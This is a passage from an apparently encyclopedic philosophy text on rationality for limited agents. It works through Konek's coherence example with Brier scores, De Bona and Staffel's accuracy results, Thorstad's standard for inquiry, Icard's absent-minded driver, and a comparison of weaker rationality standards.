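An agent that can't reach the ideal should not always get as close to it as possible, because carrying out part of an ideal plan can be worse than not starting it. Suppose the best plan for someone is to go to a bar with friends and not drink. If they would drink once they got there, they should stay at home. Morton thinks that Weirich's principle has trouble with such cases, because the later mistake may be easy to correct even though the agent won't correct it. Staffel (2017) argues in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* that the same problem affects beliefs, and that limited agents don't always do best by forming new degrees of belief as an ideal agent would.

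An example in Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, taken from earlier work, illustrates the effects of getting closer to coherence. Joshua believes to degree 0.2 that a coin will land heads and to degree 0.2 that it will land tails. These degrees should add up to 1. He considers 20 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and for a bet that pays $1 on tails. If he sells both, he collects 40 cents but has to pay out $1 however the coin lands, so he is certain to lose 60 cents.

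We can measure the inaccuracy of his beliefs with the Brier score. For each possibility, we square the difference between his degree of belief and the truth value, which is 1 if the possibility is true and 0 if it is false. The score is the sum of these squares, so lower is better. The last column of the table assumes that the true chance of heads is 0.2.

| Belief in heads, belief in tails | Certain loss from selling both bets | Score if heads | Score if tails | Average score |
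|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 60 cents | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.35, 0.35 | 30 cents | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | None | 0.08 | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | None | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Joshua could become coherent by raising only his belief in heads, from 0.2 to 0.8. He would then be safe from the pair of bets, but if the coin landed tails, his beliefs would be much less accurate than before. So even a complete repair of an incoherence can leave an agent worse off.

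De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. For suitable measures, one such way is to move straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs, which for Joshua are 0.5 and 0.5. The first three rows of the table follow this path. At each step, his score improves whether the coin lands heads or tails, and his certain loss shrinks, so he benefits even if he stops halfway.

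Geometry explains why this works for the Brier score. If we plot belief in heads against belief in tails, all coherent beliefs lie on a line, as do the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The shortest path from Joshua's beliefs to the line meets it at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, his score is the squared distance to the line, 0.18, plus the squared distance from that meeting point to the truth, 0.5. Moving his beliefs straight towards the line reduces the first distance without changing the second.

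But a guaranteed improvement may not be the best one available. Konek's Joshua knows that the chance of heads is 0.2, so he should move towards beliefs of 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the coin might land heads, but it gives him a much better score on average.

The difference can affect his decisions. Suppose Joshua uses his belief in heads to choose between a cautious gamble that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails and a bold one that pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. If that belief is 0.2, he values the cautious gamble at 3.8 and the bold one at 4.6, so he correctly takes the bold one. If he raises his belief to 0.5, the values become 3.5 and 2.5, and he takes the cautious one. Raising his belief protects him from the pair of bets but loses him 0.8 in expected utility.

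As Konek notes, Staffel accepts that the best correction depends on the agent's evidence and on whether it has better uses for its effort, and she doesn't claim that everyone should move towards the nearest coherent beliefs. Konek objects that the size of a guaranteed loss is a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, but the forecaster will make better decisions. Konek proposes measuring directly how well beliefs guide decisions, and proves that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of approaching coherence is sure to improve beliefs on both measures.

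These results compare an agent's beliefs with improved versions of the same beliefs. They don't show that the less incoherent of two agents is more rational. Babic objects that such comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck.

### Judging the inquiry

Some philosophers think we should evaluate how a limited agent inquires instead of how closely its beliefs or choices resemble an ideal agent's. David Thorstad defends this approach in *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024). An agent has to decide which questions to pursue, which methods to use and when to stop, and Thorstad judges these decisions by their consequences, including the time and effort they take. An agent can therefore inquire rationally and still end up with incoherent beliefs.

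Thorstad also argues that limited agents often have to choose between coherence and accuracy. For example, a forecaster might use one rule of thumb for elections and another for oil prices. If each rule works well in its own area, the forecasts may be accurate but have conflicting implications for the economy. A single model would make the forecasts consistent, but if the forecaster can only manage a very simple one, they may be less accurate in both areas.

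Thomas Icard also thinks that limited agents need a notion of rationality that takes computation into account. In *Why Be Random?* (2021), he shows that a randomizing device can help an agent with finite memory. The absent-minded driver, an example from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, illustrates how. A driver will pass two identical exits and won't remember, at the second, having passed the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Since the driver can't tell the exits apart, any fixed rule means always leaving, for 0, or always continuing, for 1. But if the driver continues with probability 2/3 at each exit, the expected utility is

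(1/3)(0) + (2/3)(1/3)(4) + (2/3)(2/3)(1) = 4/3

A driver following this rule will leave at the first exit a third of the time and get nothing. That turn looks like a mistake on its own, since continuing would have been better, but no other rule this driver could follow does better on average. As in resource-rational analysis, we have to judge the rule by comparing it with others that an agent with the same limits could use.

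Judging the inquiry answers some of Morton's worries, because a good method needn't require the agent to list its own mistakes. But we still need a standard for choices. We had to assign utilities to the driver's destinations and calculate an average to know that continuing with probability 2/3 is the best rule. Similarly, a renter about to sign a lease after a sensible search also wants to know whether the apartment is good, which she can't learn just from being told that her method was reasonable.

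### What the weaker standards still forbid

A weaker standard is useful only if agents can still violate it. Cherniak's minimal condition is very easy to satisfy, because it requires only that an agent remove some of its inconsistencies some of the time. An agent that removes a few inconsistencies one day a week would meet it. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that such conditions are too weak. Cherniak made his requirements stricter by considering which inferences are feasible for people, given how human memory works.

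| Standard | What it still forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Weirich's principle | Choosing C without checking the map at hand | Choosing C when the renter has no way to check |
| Satisficing as a standard | Taking an apartment worth 55 with an aspiration level of 80 | Taking one worth 71 over one worth 90 with a level of 65 |
| Cherniak's minimal consistency | Never removing any inconsistency | Removing a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays |
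| Thorstad's standard for inquiry | Searching for weeks to gain almost nothing | Missing the best apartment after a sensible search |

De Bona and Staffel's results aren't in the table because they help us compare an agent's beliefs before and after a correction, but don't set a level of coherence that the agent must reach.

Weirich's principle comes closest to being a single theory for all agents. An agent without limits has no excuse for mistakes, so it must maximize expected utility, as in the original theory. For other agents, the only difference is which mistakes are excused. But most verdicts depend on this, and Weirich doesn't define exactly when a mistake is too hard to correct. We can measure how many items someone can remember, but it is harder to tell whether they were unable to resist a drink or just didn't try. Without independent evidence of the limit, we could excuse any mistake,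 just as we could by choosing a suitable cost of deliberation.

Satisficing as a standard is a rival to expected utility theory, because it permits even an agent without limits to take an apartment worth 71 when one worth 90 is just as easy to get. Satisficing as a method is compatible with the theory, but it helps only with certain limits. An aspiration level is useful to a renter who can't see every apartment, but not to a driver who can't remember the last exit. We can use expected utility to compare methods for both agents, but we shouldn't expect one method to suit every kind of limit.
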